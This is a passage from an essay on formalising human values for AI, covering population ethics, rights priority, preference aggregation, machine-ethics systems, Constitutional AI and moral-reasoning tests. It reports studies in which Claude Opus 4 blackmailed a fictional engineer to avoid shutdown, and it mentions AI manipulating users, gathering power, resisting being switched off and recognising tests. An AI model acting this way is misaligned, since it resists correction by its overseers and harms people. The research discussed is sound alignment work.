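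That may be acceptable, but the same steps can be repeated from B. Each round doubles the population and lowers everyone's welfare by a fifth. After 20 rounds, about a billion people have a welfare of 1.2, and this population must be better than the original 1,000 people at 100. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who accepts every step but rejects the conclusion has circular preferences. No utility function can represent them, because some population would need a higher number than itself.

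The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved more general results, two of which Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, restates. According to the first, every complete and transitive ranking of populations implies at least one of six unwelcome claims:

- The Repugnant Conclusion: for any very happy population, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better.
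- The Sadistic Conclusion: adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living.
- The Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion: for any population in which everyone is equally happy, there is a better one of the same size with less happiness, less equally divided.
- Anti-Dominance: one population can be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is worse off.
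- Anti-Addition: it can be bad to add a group of people who are worse off than the rest, but better to add a larger group who are worse off still.
- Extreme Priority: no number of excellent new lives can make up for one person's life going from barely worth living to slightly worse than that.

The second theorem is closer to Parfit's cases. It shows that no complete and transitive ranking of populations satisfies four conditions. The first is that some population whose members all have the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose members have very low positive welfare. The second is that a loss to the best-off is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to the same level as them. The third is that the happier of two populations of the same size is better if welfare is equal within each. The fourth is that adding lives worth living while benefiting everyone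 else never makes things worse.

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have utility functions. A system that allocates medical care, for example, affects how long people live and how many children they have. He adds that learning from human feedback would not avoid the problem, because the people giving the feedback would rely on the same conflicting principles.

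His alternative is to make the system uncertain, and he proves how much uncertainty it needs. If it uses a partial ordering, it must leave at least two of the comparisons in a cycle open, because transitivity would settle a single open one from the others. If it instead assigns probabilities, at least one comparison in a cycle of n must have a probability of at least 1/n of being wrong. No consistent ranking satisfies all n comparisons, so their probabilities of being wrong add up to at least 1. For Parfit's three populations, a person who also thinks that A is better than B must therefore give at least one of her three judgments a probability of at least 1/3 of being wrong.

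Another option is to accept one of the six claims, as some philosophers do with the Repugnant Conclusion. In 2021 a group of 29 philosophers and economists argued that nobody should dismiss a theory just because it implies that conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI while people disagree so much. This is a good reason for caution about decisions that affect who will exist, but a much weaker reason to avoid utility functions elsewhere, because the theorems don't apply when the same people will exist whatever the system does.

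### Values that come first

Many people think that some rights outweigh any amount of welfare. On this view, whichever option better protects those rights is better, and welfare matters only when the options protect them equally well. Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

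The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function can represent a strict priority of one value over another if both vary continuously. Suppose r measures the protection of rights and w measures welfare, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and rights take priority. For every level of r, the utility of (r, 1) must be higher than the utility of (r, 0), so there is a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels of r can't overlap, because an option with a higher r always has higher utility, whatever its w. Every gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of r. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no such utility function exists.

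In practice, people usually count violations of rights in whole numbers, which avoids Debreu's problem. If v is the number of violations and w runs from 0 to 100, the function

u = w − 101v

ranks every outcome with fewer violations above every outcome with more. But under risk, the priority disappears. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation lowers expected utility by only 0.101, so an AI maximising this function would accept it for a welfare gain of 1. If no gain in welfare can justify even the smallest risk of a violation, the preferences break the continuity axiom and no utility function represents them.

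Few people would want such strict priority anyway. Every criminal conviction carries some risk of punishing an innocent person, and every car journey carries some risk of killing someone, so an absolute duty to avoid these risks would rule out courts and driving. One could instead forbid only acts whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 5 percent, but Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006 that thresholds lead to contradictions. If two acts each carry an independent 4 percent risk, each is permissible alone, but doing both is forbidden because the combined risk is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 percent.

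The problem is worse for an AI because it may make so many decisions. If the limit on each decision is a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, a million independent decisions at that limit would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. Designers could limit the system's total risk instead, but to set that limit they would have to weigh rights against welfare after all.

### Refused trade-offs and insensitivity to numbers

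If no value has strict priority, the learner needs to know how much of one value a person would give up for another. People often refuse to say. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studies taboo trade-offs, which set something people regard as sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. He and his colleagues ran the experiment about the hospital administrator who hesitated between a boy's life and a million dollars. People who read about this choice were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign, which the researchers interpreted as a kind of moral cleansing.

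Money can even make an offer less attractive. In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues described hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Each deal involved giving up something that many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Participants who held it sacred were angrier and more supportive of violence when the deal also included material benefits. They were less angry when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

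A learner that took such refusals literally would assign infinite value to lives and land, yet the same people accept small risks to life whenever they drive. Their refusals may express loyalty rather than a rate at which they would trade these things for money, since it is hard to trust a friend who would name a price for your life. The learner can still use the refusals as evidence of which offers people find insulting.

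When people do name a price, it may hardly depend on how much they would get for it. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. That is 4 cents per bird in the first group and 0.044 cents in the last, about 90 times less. In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues found a related effect with human lives. People thought saving 4,500 refugees was less worthwhile in a large camp than in a small one.

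A curve fitted to the first and last bird answers makes value grow with roughly the 0.02 power of the number saved, so saving twice as many birds is only 1.4 percent better. An AI with this utility function would assign almost no extra value to saving the second half of a flock. Most people would probably reject that if they saw the quantities side by side. A learner should therefore ask people to compare quantities directly, although this leaves the problem of deciding which of a person's answers to believe.

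Wrong exchange rates can do serious harm even when the utility function includes everything people value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant's AI that cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Suppose a and b measure two goods, a² + b² can be at most 100, and people's true utility is 2a + b. The best possible combination is worth 22.4, but an AI that maximises a + 2b picks one worth only 17.9.

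Other errors are worse. Cross and colleagues prove that for every combination in which neither good can increase without the other decreasing, some utility function that increases with both goods would lead the AI to choose that combination. In this example, the worst such combination is a = 0 and b = 10, which is worth 10. The proof shows that such functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

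### Several people and several theories

An AI that serves many people also has to weigh their interests against each other. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if everyone's preferences and the AI's own all satisfy the four axioms, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the theorem also requires people to share the same beliefs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, on the grounds that someone who might turn out to be anybody would choose them. But since each person's utility function has an arbitrary unit, equal weights mean nothing until someone decides how to compare the units.

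*Combining individual preference utility functions* considers weighting people's utilities by the intensity of their preferences. It raises the objection that many preferences concern other people's lives. For example, if a large majority wants everyone to follow its religion, its combined preferences could outweigh those of the minority who would have to convert.

The problem of units also arises for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She could choose the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of the theories' scores for it, weighted by how probable she thinks each theory is. Or she could imagine a moral parliament, an idea Nick Bostrom developed with Toby Ord. Each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what she should do. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to AI alignment.

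Suppose the woman on the footbridge assigns a probability of 60 percent to a theory of rights and 40 percent to utilitarianism. She has to decide whether to push the stranger and, separately, whether to give a tenth of her income to charity. Under each theory, each act has a score relative to doing nothing.

| Act | Theory of rights (60%) | Utilitarianism (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Push the stranger | −10 | +4 |
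| Give to charity | −1 | +10 |

The expected choiceworthiness of pushing is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 4 = −4.4, and that of giving is 3.4, so she should refuse to push and give the money. But the unit of each theory's scores is arbitrary. If she divides the scores of the theory of rights by five, the expected choiceworthiness of pushing rises to 0.4, and she should push.

In a parliament that votes on each act by simple majority, the delegates for the theory of rights win both votes, so she neither pushes nor gives. Bostrom suggested that the delegates should instead bargain as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes. Without a deal, the expected score is 0.4 × (−11) = −4.4 for the theory of rights and 0.4 × 14 = 5.6 for utilitarianism. If the delegates agree that she won't push but will give, the scores are −1 and 10, so both theories do better. Like the Nash product,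 this bargain doesn't depend on the units of each theory's scores.

The result depends on the bargaining rules and on which decisions the delegates can trade against each other. Votes can also form a cycle. If three equal groups of delegates rank three options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Eckersley argues that a parliament doesn't escape the impossibility theorems either. If its decisions form a complete and transitive ranking, the theorems apply to that ranking.

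### Merging partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong proposes merging a person's preferences into a single utility function, although he accepts that they are incomplete and contradictory. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his approach as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, in which humans supply the right assumptions and the AI does most of the inference. The approach starts from partial preferences, in which a person compares two situations that differ in only one respect. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be less jealous, then change the weights given to other preferences.

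*Full toy model for preference learning* illustrates the method with a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot's preferences conflict slightly, so the method finds a compromise. Suppose the robot prefers a cube in the right bin to one on the floor by 3 points, and one on the floor to one in the wrong bin by 1 point. It should then prefer the right bin to the wrong one by 4 points, but when asked, it reports a difference of only 2. A least-squares compromise would set the three differences at 2.33, 0.33 and 2.67.

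The robot also has two preferences about its preferences. It wants to treat cubes and eggs alike, but this preference is too weak to remove all the differences in how it treats them. It also wants to count only preferences that involve the bins, which removes its dislike of leaving objects on the conveyor belt.

The method also has to fill in missing preferences. The robot has no view on whether an egg is better off on the belt or elsewhere, so the method assumes that the two are equally good on average, which gives eggs on parts of the belt an oddly high value. This hardly matters for eggs, but for the woman who can't compare political freedom with material security, a similar assumption would give freedom a value relative to security that she has never accepted. A commenter adds that people struggle, without realising it, to use a consistent scale when values differ by several orders of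 magnitude, as in the bird survey. A least-squares compromise would carry such errors into the utility function.

Armstrong replies that the result only needs to be adequate. Almost any sensible way of merging people's preferences would rank a world of total loneliness very low, so an AI maximising the result should avoid it. This is plausible for disasters people can already imagine, but less reassuring about values they have never thought to mention, which are the ones Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot drives to their minimum.

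### Limits and uncertainty

An AI could treat some values as limits and maximise the others within them, instead of ranking everything. For example, it could increase welfare only in ways that violate no rights and keep total risk below a set level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter version, in which the robot must leave every attribute missing from its utility function unchanged. This prevents the harm in their model, but it may also prevent any benefit. The content site in the table already uses all its resources, so the algorithm can't improve anything if diversity and well-being must stay at 7.

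They show that the robot can reach the best possible state if people keep changing its goal. At each step, the robot trades off only two attributes, the one that currently adds most to true utility for the same resources and the one that adds least, and holds the rest constant. Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and know how much each matters, and if they could do that, they would hardly need an incomplete function. Neth suggests the more modest rule of letting the system run until things seem to be getting worse and then stopping it. This assumes that people will notice in time and that the system will let them switch it off.

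A value learner could also keep several utility functions and act only when they all rank the same option highest. For the woman deciding whether to emigrate, it could find her the better-paid job, which every function ranks higher, and let her decide whether to move. Eckersley suggests a similar rule for probabilities. The system takes the option most likely to be best if that option's probability leads by a wide enough margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. He also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain goals will not try to disempower other agents unless those agents threaten a wide range of goals. He has no proof of this, and an uncertain system might still gather power to keep its options open.

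Uncertainty about the right utility function protects people only if the set of candidates includes one close to the truth. If every candidate omits the same value, some plans that destroy it will score well on all of them. A cautious designer can include more candidates, but fewer plans will then score well on all of them, and a system that waits for such a plan will sometimes do harm by doing nothing.

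### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target even if they are complete. Li (2026) reports in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that philosophers increasingly question whether a system aligned with people's preferences is aligned with their values. One reason is that people construct their preferences from values and other reasons. As Sotala also objected, a record of preferences leaves those reasons out, so it is a poor guide to what someone would want in a new situation. Preferences also change, and an AI that aims to satisfy them could do so by changing them. Some preferences, such as a wish to hurt someone, don't deserve to be satisfied.

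They accept utility functions for narrow tasks. People buying groceries are usually happy to trade price against quality, and a function that captures this trade-off is harmless if the system does nothing else. Combining many such functions is riskier. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for each easy request it completes and 4 for each hard one, and maximises its total over all requests. It then has an incentive to persuade its user to make easier requests.

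They propose instead aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role and that the affected people would negotiate. A good assistant would not pretend to know everything its user wants, and it would refuse to help her harm others. If she were deciding whether to emigrate, it would help her understand both options without judging which is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think current training already works partly like this, because the people who rate a language model's answers judge whether those answers are helpful or harmless rather than which ones they personally enjoy.

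People disagree about norms too, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that norms are much easier to agree on than a ranking of every possible outcome, and that disagreement does little harm when a system affects only its user. If real negotiation fails, they would fall back on what people would hypothetically agree to, which someone would then have to work out.

Their case is convincing for personal assistants but less so for a system that has to distribute something scarce. The norm "toss a coin when two claims are equal" can settle the choice between Ann and Bea without a utility function. But suppose Ann would gain ten more years of life from the kidney and Bea has waited two years longer for it. The norm would then have to specify how many years of life make up for a year of waiting, which is again an exchange rate.

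## Reflective equilibrium in the design and training of AI systems

People can rarely say how much of one value they would trade for another, but their verdicts on particular cases may reveal how they balance the two. In the 2000s, researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines decide ethically, began to derive principles from cases on which ethicists agreed. Most developers of language models now write the principles first and train the model to follow them. Reflective equilibrium requires adjusting principles to fit judgments about cases and adjusting those judgments to fit principles, but most systems so far have used only one of these adjustments.

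### Learning a principle from agreed cases

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson first wrote a program called Jeremy, which chose the action expected to produce the most pleasure. Because this approach could permit killing one person to save five, they abandoned it for W. D. Ross's theory, in which people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross left it to intuition which duty is stronger in a given case. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) used Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium to look for a more definite rule.

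Their system, MedEthEx, deals with one dilemma, in which a patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores each action from −2 to +2 on three duties. In one training case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months with little pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer.

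| Duty | Try again | Accept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Benefiting the patient | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Respecting autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The ethicists' answer is to try again. The program learns from this in three steps:

1. It starts with a rule so general that every action counts as better than every other. The rule therefore approves of trying again, but also of accepting.
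2. It raises the minimum differences that the rule requires until the rule no longer approves of the wrong answer. Here it ends up requiring an advantage of at least 1 in preventing harm and a disadvantage of no more than 2 in autonomy.
3. If these minimums exclude the right answer in another case, it adds a second set of minimums, and an action then needs to meet only one of the sets.

After four training cases, the program had four sets of minimums. These amount to the rule that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The dilemma has only 18 possible cases (three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy), and the rule also gave the accepted answers in the other 14.

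No set of positive weights on the three duties could reproduce this rule. If a refusal is not fully autonomous and would cause some harm, trying again and accepting the refusal differ by 2 in harm and 2 in autonomy. The rule requires trying again, so harm must have more weight than autonomy. If a refusal is fully autonomous but would cause severe harm, the two options differ by 4 in harm and 3 in autonomy. The rule requires accepting the refusal, so three times the weight of autonomy must exceed four times the weight of harm, which is impossible if harm has more weight. But suitable weights would exist on a different scale, such as one where the ethicist scored respect for a fully autonomous refusal as +10 instead of +2.

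MedEthEx learned how to balance the duties, but a person still had to score how far each action respected them, and much of the moral reasoning also goes into those scores. In another training case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The ethicists count his refusal as fully autonomous, so the health worker should let him die. Someone who thought his upbringing had left him no real choice would enter a different score, and under the same rule the health worker might then have to try again to change his mind.

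### When two cases contradict each other

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a later system that also helps ethicists discover which features of a case matter. Suppose they decide that a car should take control from a driver who is speeding, but not from one who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. If the program represents only speed and the driver's autonomy, the two cases look identical but have opposite answers. The program detects the contradiction and prompts them to add a feature, such as harm to people, or to use a finer scale for an existing one.

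To test the principles, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 percent. One of them was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 85 percent. About 60 percent of the questions were also training cases, so the result is weaker evidence of agreement on new cases than the total suggests. The ethicists disagreed with the system most often about refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx had started from because the researchers expected agreement there.

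In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's, and that the method doesn't help where ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson reply that machines shouldn't make decisions in such cases, but Hooker and Kim point out that doing nothing is also a decision.

Another of their objections is less convincing. They imagine a company that gives false testimony against a manager to please the media and raise its share price. If ten thousand people benefit, they argue, the system must score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid it, but only −2 if one person benefits. This would be a problem for a system that adds up its scores. MedEthEx uses minimums instead, one of which lets a large enough difference in autonomy settle the case whatever the benefits.

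Hooker and Kim would derive rules from consistency instead of intuition. A person may act for a reason only if she can rationally believe that the reason would still apply if everyone who had it acted the same way. Stealing a watch because nobody is guarding it fails this test, since the shop would hire guards if everyone did so. The approach doesn't need ethicists' verdicts, but someone still has to state the thief's reason at the right level of generality.

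The Andersons' systems carry out half of reflective equilibrium. They can revise a principle to fit a new case, but the ethicists never revise their verdict on a case to fit the principle. When two verdicts conflict, GenEth treats both as correct and attributes the conflict to a missing feature, even though one of the verdicts could be a mistake.

### Formalising and evaluating

*Computational ethics*, which the Andersons later co-wrote with Awad and others, proposes a broader loop. In the first phase, researchers formalise moral views, from philosophers' principles to the public's intuitions, precisely enough for a program to use. In the second, they evaluate what the program does and how it affects people. They then revise the formal version and repeat both phases until the principles fit a representative set of intuitions.

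Kidney exchange is their main example. A program could begin by maximising the number of patients who receive a compatible kidney. Several allocations may help the same number of patients but not the same people, so the researchers might break ties by a feature that the public considers relevant, such as general health. When they evaluate the program, the researchers could then find that poorer patients lose out because poverty has given many of them other illnesses. This would make explicit a concern about fairness that was already part of people's judgments but that nobody had stated. The researchers would add it to the program and evaluate the new version.

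In their second example, allocating intensive care in a pandemic, the loop can also change human judgments. Clinicians often follow criteria they are not aware of, and these can differ between clinicians. An algorithm that learned from their past decisions could identify the criteria, and ethicists and clinicians, with input from the public, would then decide which are sound and which are biases. A clinician might learn that she has been giving less care to a certain group and change how she decides.

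Both examples are hypothetical. In practice, researchers would find it hard to know when to stop revising the program, because people sometimes give a different answer when asked again which patient should get a kidney. The researchers could mistake this instability for a conflict between the principles and the intuitions, and keep revising a program that was already good enough.

### Training on a written constitution

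Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, begins with written principles. A language model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, an AI system compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace human ratings.

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that training of this kind resembles wide reflective equilibrium, although its designers probably did not intend this. The text a model first learns from is like a person's raw intuitions, a confused mixture that includes prejudice and error. Selected examples and human ratings are like considered judgments. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, supplies counterexamples. Brophy's main counterexample is a test in which Claude Opus 4, which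 behaved well in ordinary use, threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down.

The comparison is loose in places. Brophy's table lists drafts of a constitution as considered judgments, its final principles as moral principles, and constitutions again as background theories. The last classification matters most, because a constitution that a company writes to express its own moral views would fail Daniels's requirement that background theories be independent. Brophy accepts that a constitution is an instruction for the model rather than an independent theory, and that the designers do the reflecting.

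Brophy stresses that constitutional AI differs from reflective equilibrium in that judgments about cases seldom change the principles. Suppose a constitution requires a model to keep confidences, and reviewers repeatedly think the model was wrong to stay silent when someone was in danger. In reflective equilibrium, they would have to reconsider either the principle or their verdicts. In constitutional AI, the system that compares the answers applies the principle as written, so it keeps rewarding silence until someone at the company edits the text. The Andersons' programs, by contrast, can revise a principle but not a verdict.

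Brophy suggests measuring how often a model's judgments conflict with its constitution and having people review a principle when the conflicts persist. Another program could detect contradictions automatically. This measure seems useful for finding problems, but Brophy also describes it as a possible "moral loss function", a quantity that training would reduce. Training on it would be riskier, because a model could lower its score by wording its answers more vaguely.

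### How Anthropic revises its constitution

Anthropic published a new version of its constitution in January 2026, after Brophy wrote. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as an attempt to teach the model how to think and not just what to do. The constitution has more than 20,000 words and gives reasons for most of its guidance. According to *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), Anthropic uses it directly in both supervised learning, where the model imitates examples, and reinforcement learning.

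In the document, Anthropic asks Claude to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, which is close to a definition of reflective equilibrium. The company calls the text provisional and expects to revise it. It has asked Claude models for comments and says their disagreement could change its decisions. Brophy's criticism is therefore partly out of date, because there is now a recognised way for judgments to influence the principles.

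But that influence depends on the company. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, points out that the constitution gives final authority to Anthropic's own "legitimate decision-making processes". Anthropic doesn't specify whose judgments, or how many, would be enough to change a principle. During training itself, the document still shapes the answers, not the other way round.

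Some parts of the constitution are also closed to reflection. Claude must never help anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, for example, however good the argument seems. It must also prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical judgments. Rawls allowed no such exceptions, since any judgment might have to change. The exceptions are still reasonable because reflecting well does not require changing one's mind after every lost debate, and Claude talks to millions of people, some of whom will look for an argument that leads it to do something terrible.

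Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's agreement with the constitution is weak evidence that its principles are right, because the company trained Claude on them. Disagreement is more informative, since it would have persisted despite that training.

### Principles from above and values from below

Another proposal is to give a model fixed principles and also let it learn values from people. Yi, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, call this "Equilibrium Alignment". The model's answer y to a request x should follow the distribution

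P(y | x, v₁, v₂, …, vₖ),

where v₁ to vₖ are universal principles such as fairness. The model would also infer a further value v′, the one that best explains how people judge its answers in a particular culture or situation. The principles would limit the prejudices that the model picks up from its users, while v′ would adapt its behaviour to local circumstances.

Yi and colleagues give the universal principles high priority, but they offer no experiment and don't say what happens when the principles conflict with the learned values. If the principles always take precedence, the learned values only fill gaps and can't correct a bad principle. If the learned values sometimes take precedence, a widespread prejudice could override fairness. The outcome depends on the weight given to each, much as the formal model of reflective equilibrium depends on the weights for account and faithfulness.

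### Training on reasons

A developer who has settled on principles can train a model on correct verdicts alone or also on the reasons for them. Reasons might help because a few verdicts fit many rules. A model that has learned not to blackmail an engineer could have picked up a rule about engineers, about blackmail, or about harming people to protect itself. A stated reason indicates which rule the developer had in mind.

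*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on older Claude models by measuring agentic misalignment, here meaning harmful actions a model takes in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 percent of trials in some versions of the test.

According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, Anthropic trained a model on good responses to situations resembling the test, which reduced the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 percent. When the same responses also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3 percent. The responses with deliberation were presumably longer, which may explain part of the difference.

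The second experiment is more interesting because its training data looked much less like the test. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. The model gives careful advice and is never under threat itself. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of data that imitated the test. Training on the imitations also did not improve the model's results in separate audits of its behaviour.

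Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. CalcSnippets' *Anthropic Says It Taught Claude Why Misalignment Is Wrong* (2026) reports a reduction from 65 to 19 percent, although neither kind of text resembled the test. The researchers then checked whether reinforcement learning would erase such gains. Versions of a small model that started out better aligned remained better throughout at avoiding misconduct and following the constitution.

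Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this test. That is an improvement, but the test covers only a few kinds of misconduct that almost everybody condemns. A model that has stopped blackmailing people may still be a poor guide to whether a doctor should accept a patient's refusal. Newer models might also recognise such a well-known test.

In December 2026, writing for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, Jack Lindsey said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the result from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that training on reasons generalises better than training on verdicts, not that it generalises everywhere. A developer who wants a model to apply a principle in medicine,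 finance and war should therefore test the model in all three.

### Testing the reasoning as well as the answer

The Andersons' test compared a system's answers with those of ethicists. Brophy regards passing such a test as necessary but not sufficient, because a model can imitate an expert's answers without reasoning soundly. Yi and colleagues make a related distinction between moral judgment and moral action. A model may give the standard answer when asked a moral question and then violate the same value while writing a story or analysing data.

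*MoReBench*, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, tests models' moral reasoning directly. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 expert-written criteria for judging how a model reasons about them. A criterion might require the model to identify a certain consideration, weigh it against another, or give usable advice. Another 150 examples test whether a model can reason within each of five ethical theories.

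Chiu and colleagues found that models handled some ethical theories, including act utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, better than others. They also found that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it reasoned about ethics. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will reason better about ethics, although current models are far ahead of those tested.

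The weakness of such criteria is that a model can mention every relevant consideration without any of them affecting its answer. Brophy warns that models can invent explanations after the fact. A better test would be to change a consideration and see whether the answer changes. If a model says it refused to read a colleague's file because the colleague had not consented, it should be willing to read the file once the colleague consents. If it still refuses, the lack of consent was not its reason, or at least not its only one.

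The same approach can test whether a model's judgments are consistent across cases. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) compares the judgments of humans, base language models and fine-tuned models on classic dilemmas while varying the identities of the people in each dilemma. An impartial model should give the same answer when only the names or nationalities change.

Even a small rate of lapses makes a stated principle unreliable as a description of what a model will do. If a model applies its principle correctly in 95 percent of cases, and its lapses are independent, it has a 36 percent chance of getting 20 cases in a row right. In earlier experiments, relabelling the options was enough to change models' moral answers, which suggests that some lapses have trivial causes. People, including philosophers, are inconsistent too, but a single model's lapses can affect far more people because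 it may advise millions.

### Agreement that hides a conflict

Neuman sees a role for language models in wide reflective equilibrium because they can compare principles, invent counterexamples and point out inconsistent judgments. But he warns that they may produce "polished reconciliations where genuine disagreement remains". Training rewards a calm tone that acknowledges every side and recommends compromise. Responses like this can sound wise while avoiding whose interests have to give way.

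The formal model of reflective equilibrium helps to show why this worry is serious. It records every revision, so the woman who gives up her rule against using a death as a means can see that she has done so. But a language model can write three fluent paragraphs in which the rule stops appearing, and she may then accept a conclusion without noticing that she has given up the rule.

*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) proposes a system that would make such losses easier to notice. People and an AI system would share a record of principles, past judgments and background theories, and either could object when a decision doesn't fit the record. They would then discuss what to change and log their reasons, but the people would make the final decision. Jonker and colleagues illustrate the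 system with a negotiation but have not tested it.

In their example, someone wants an AI system to help her negotiate fairly, and fairness could mean dividing the proceeds by investment, equally or by need. Suppose she and her partner have 100 units to divide. She invested 80 percent of the money, but her partner's needs outweigh hers by 70 to 30. She would get 80 units by investment, 50 by equality and 30 by need. None of these principles supports the average, about 53, though a system that tried to please everyone might recommend it as a balanced solution. The system would help her more by showing her all three divisions and asking which principle she and her partner can both accept.
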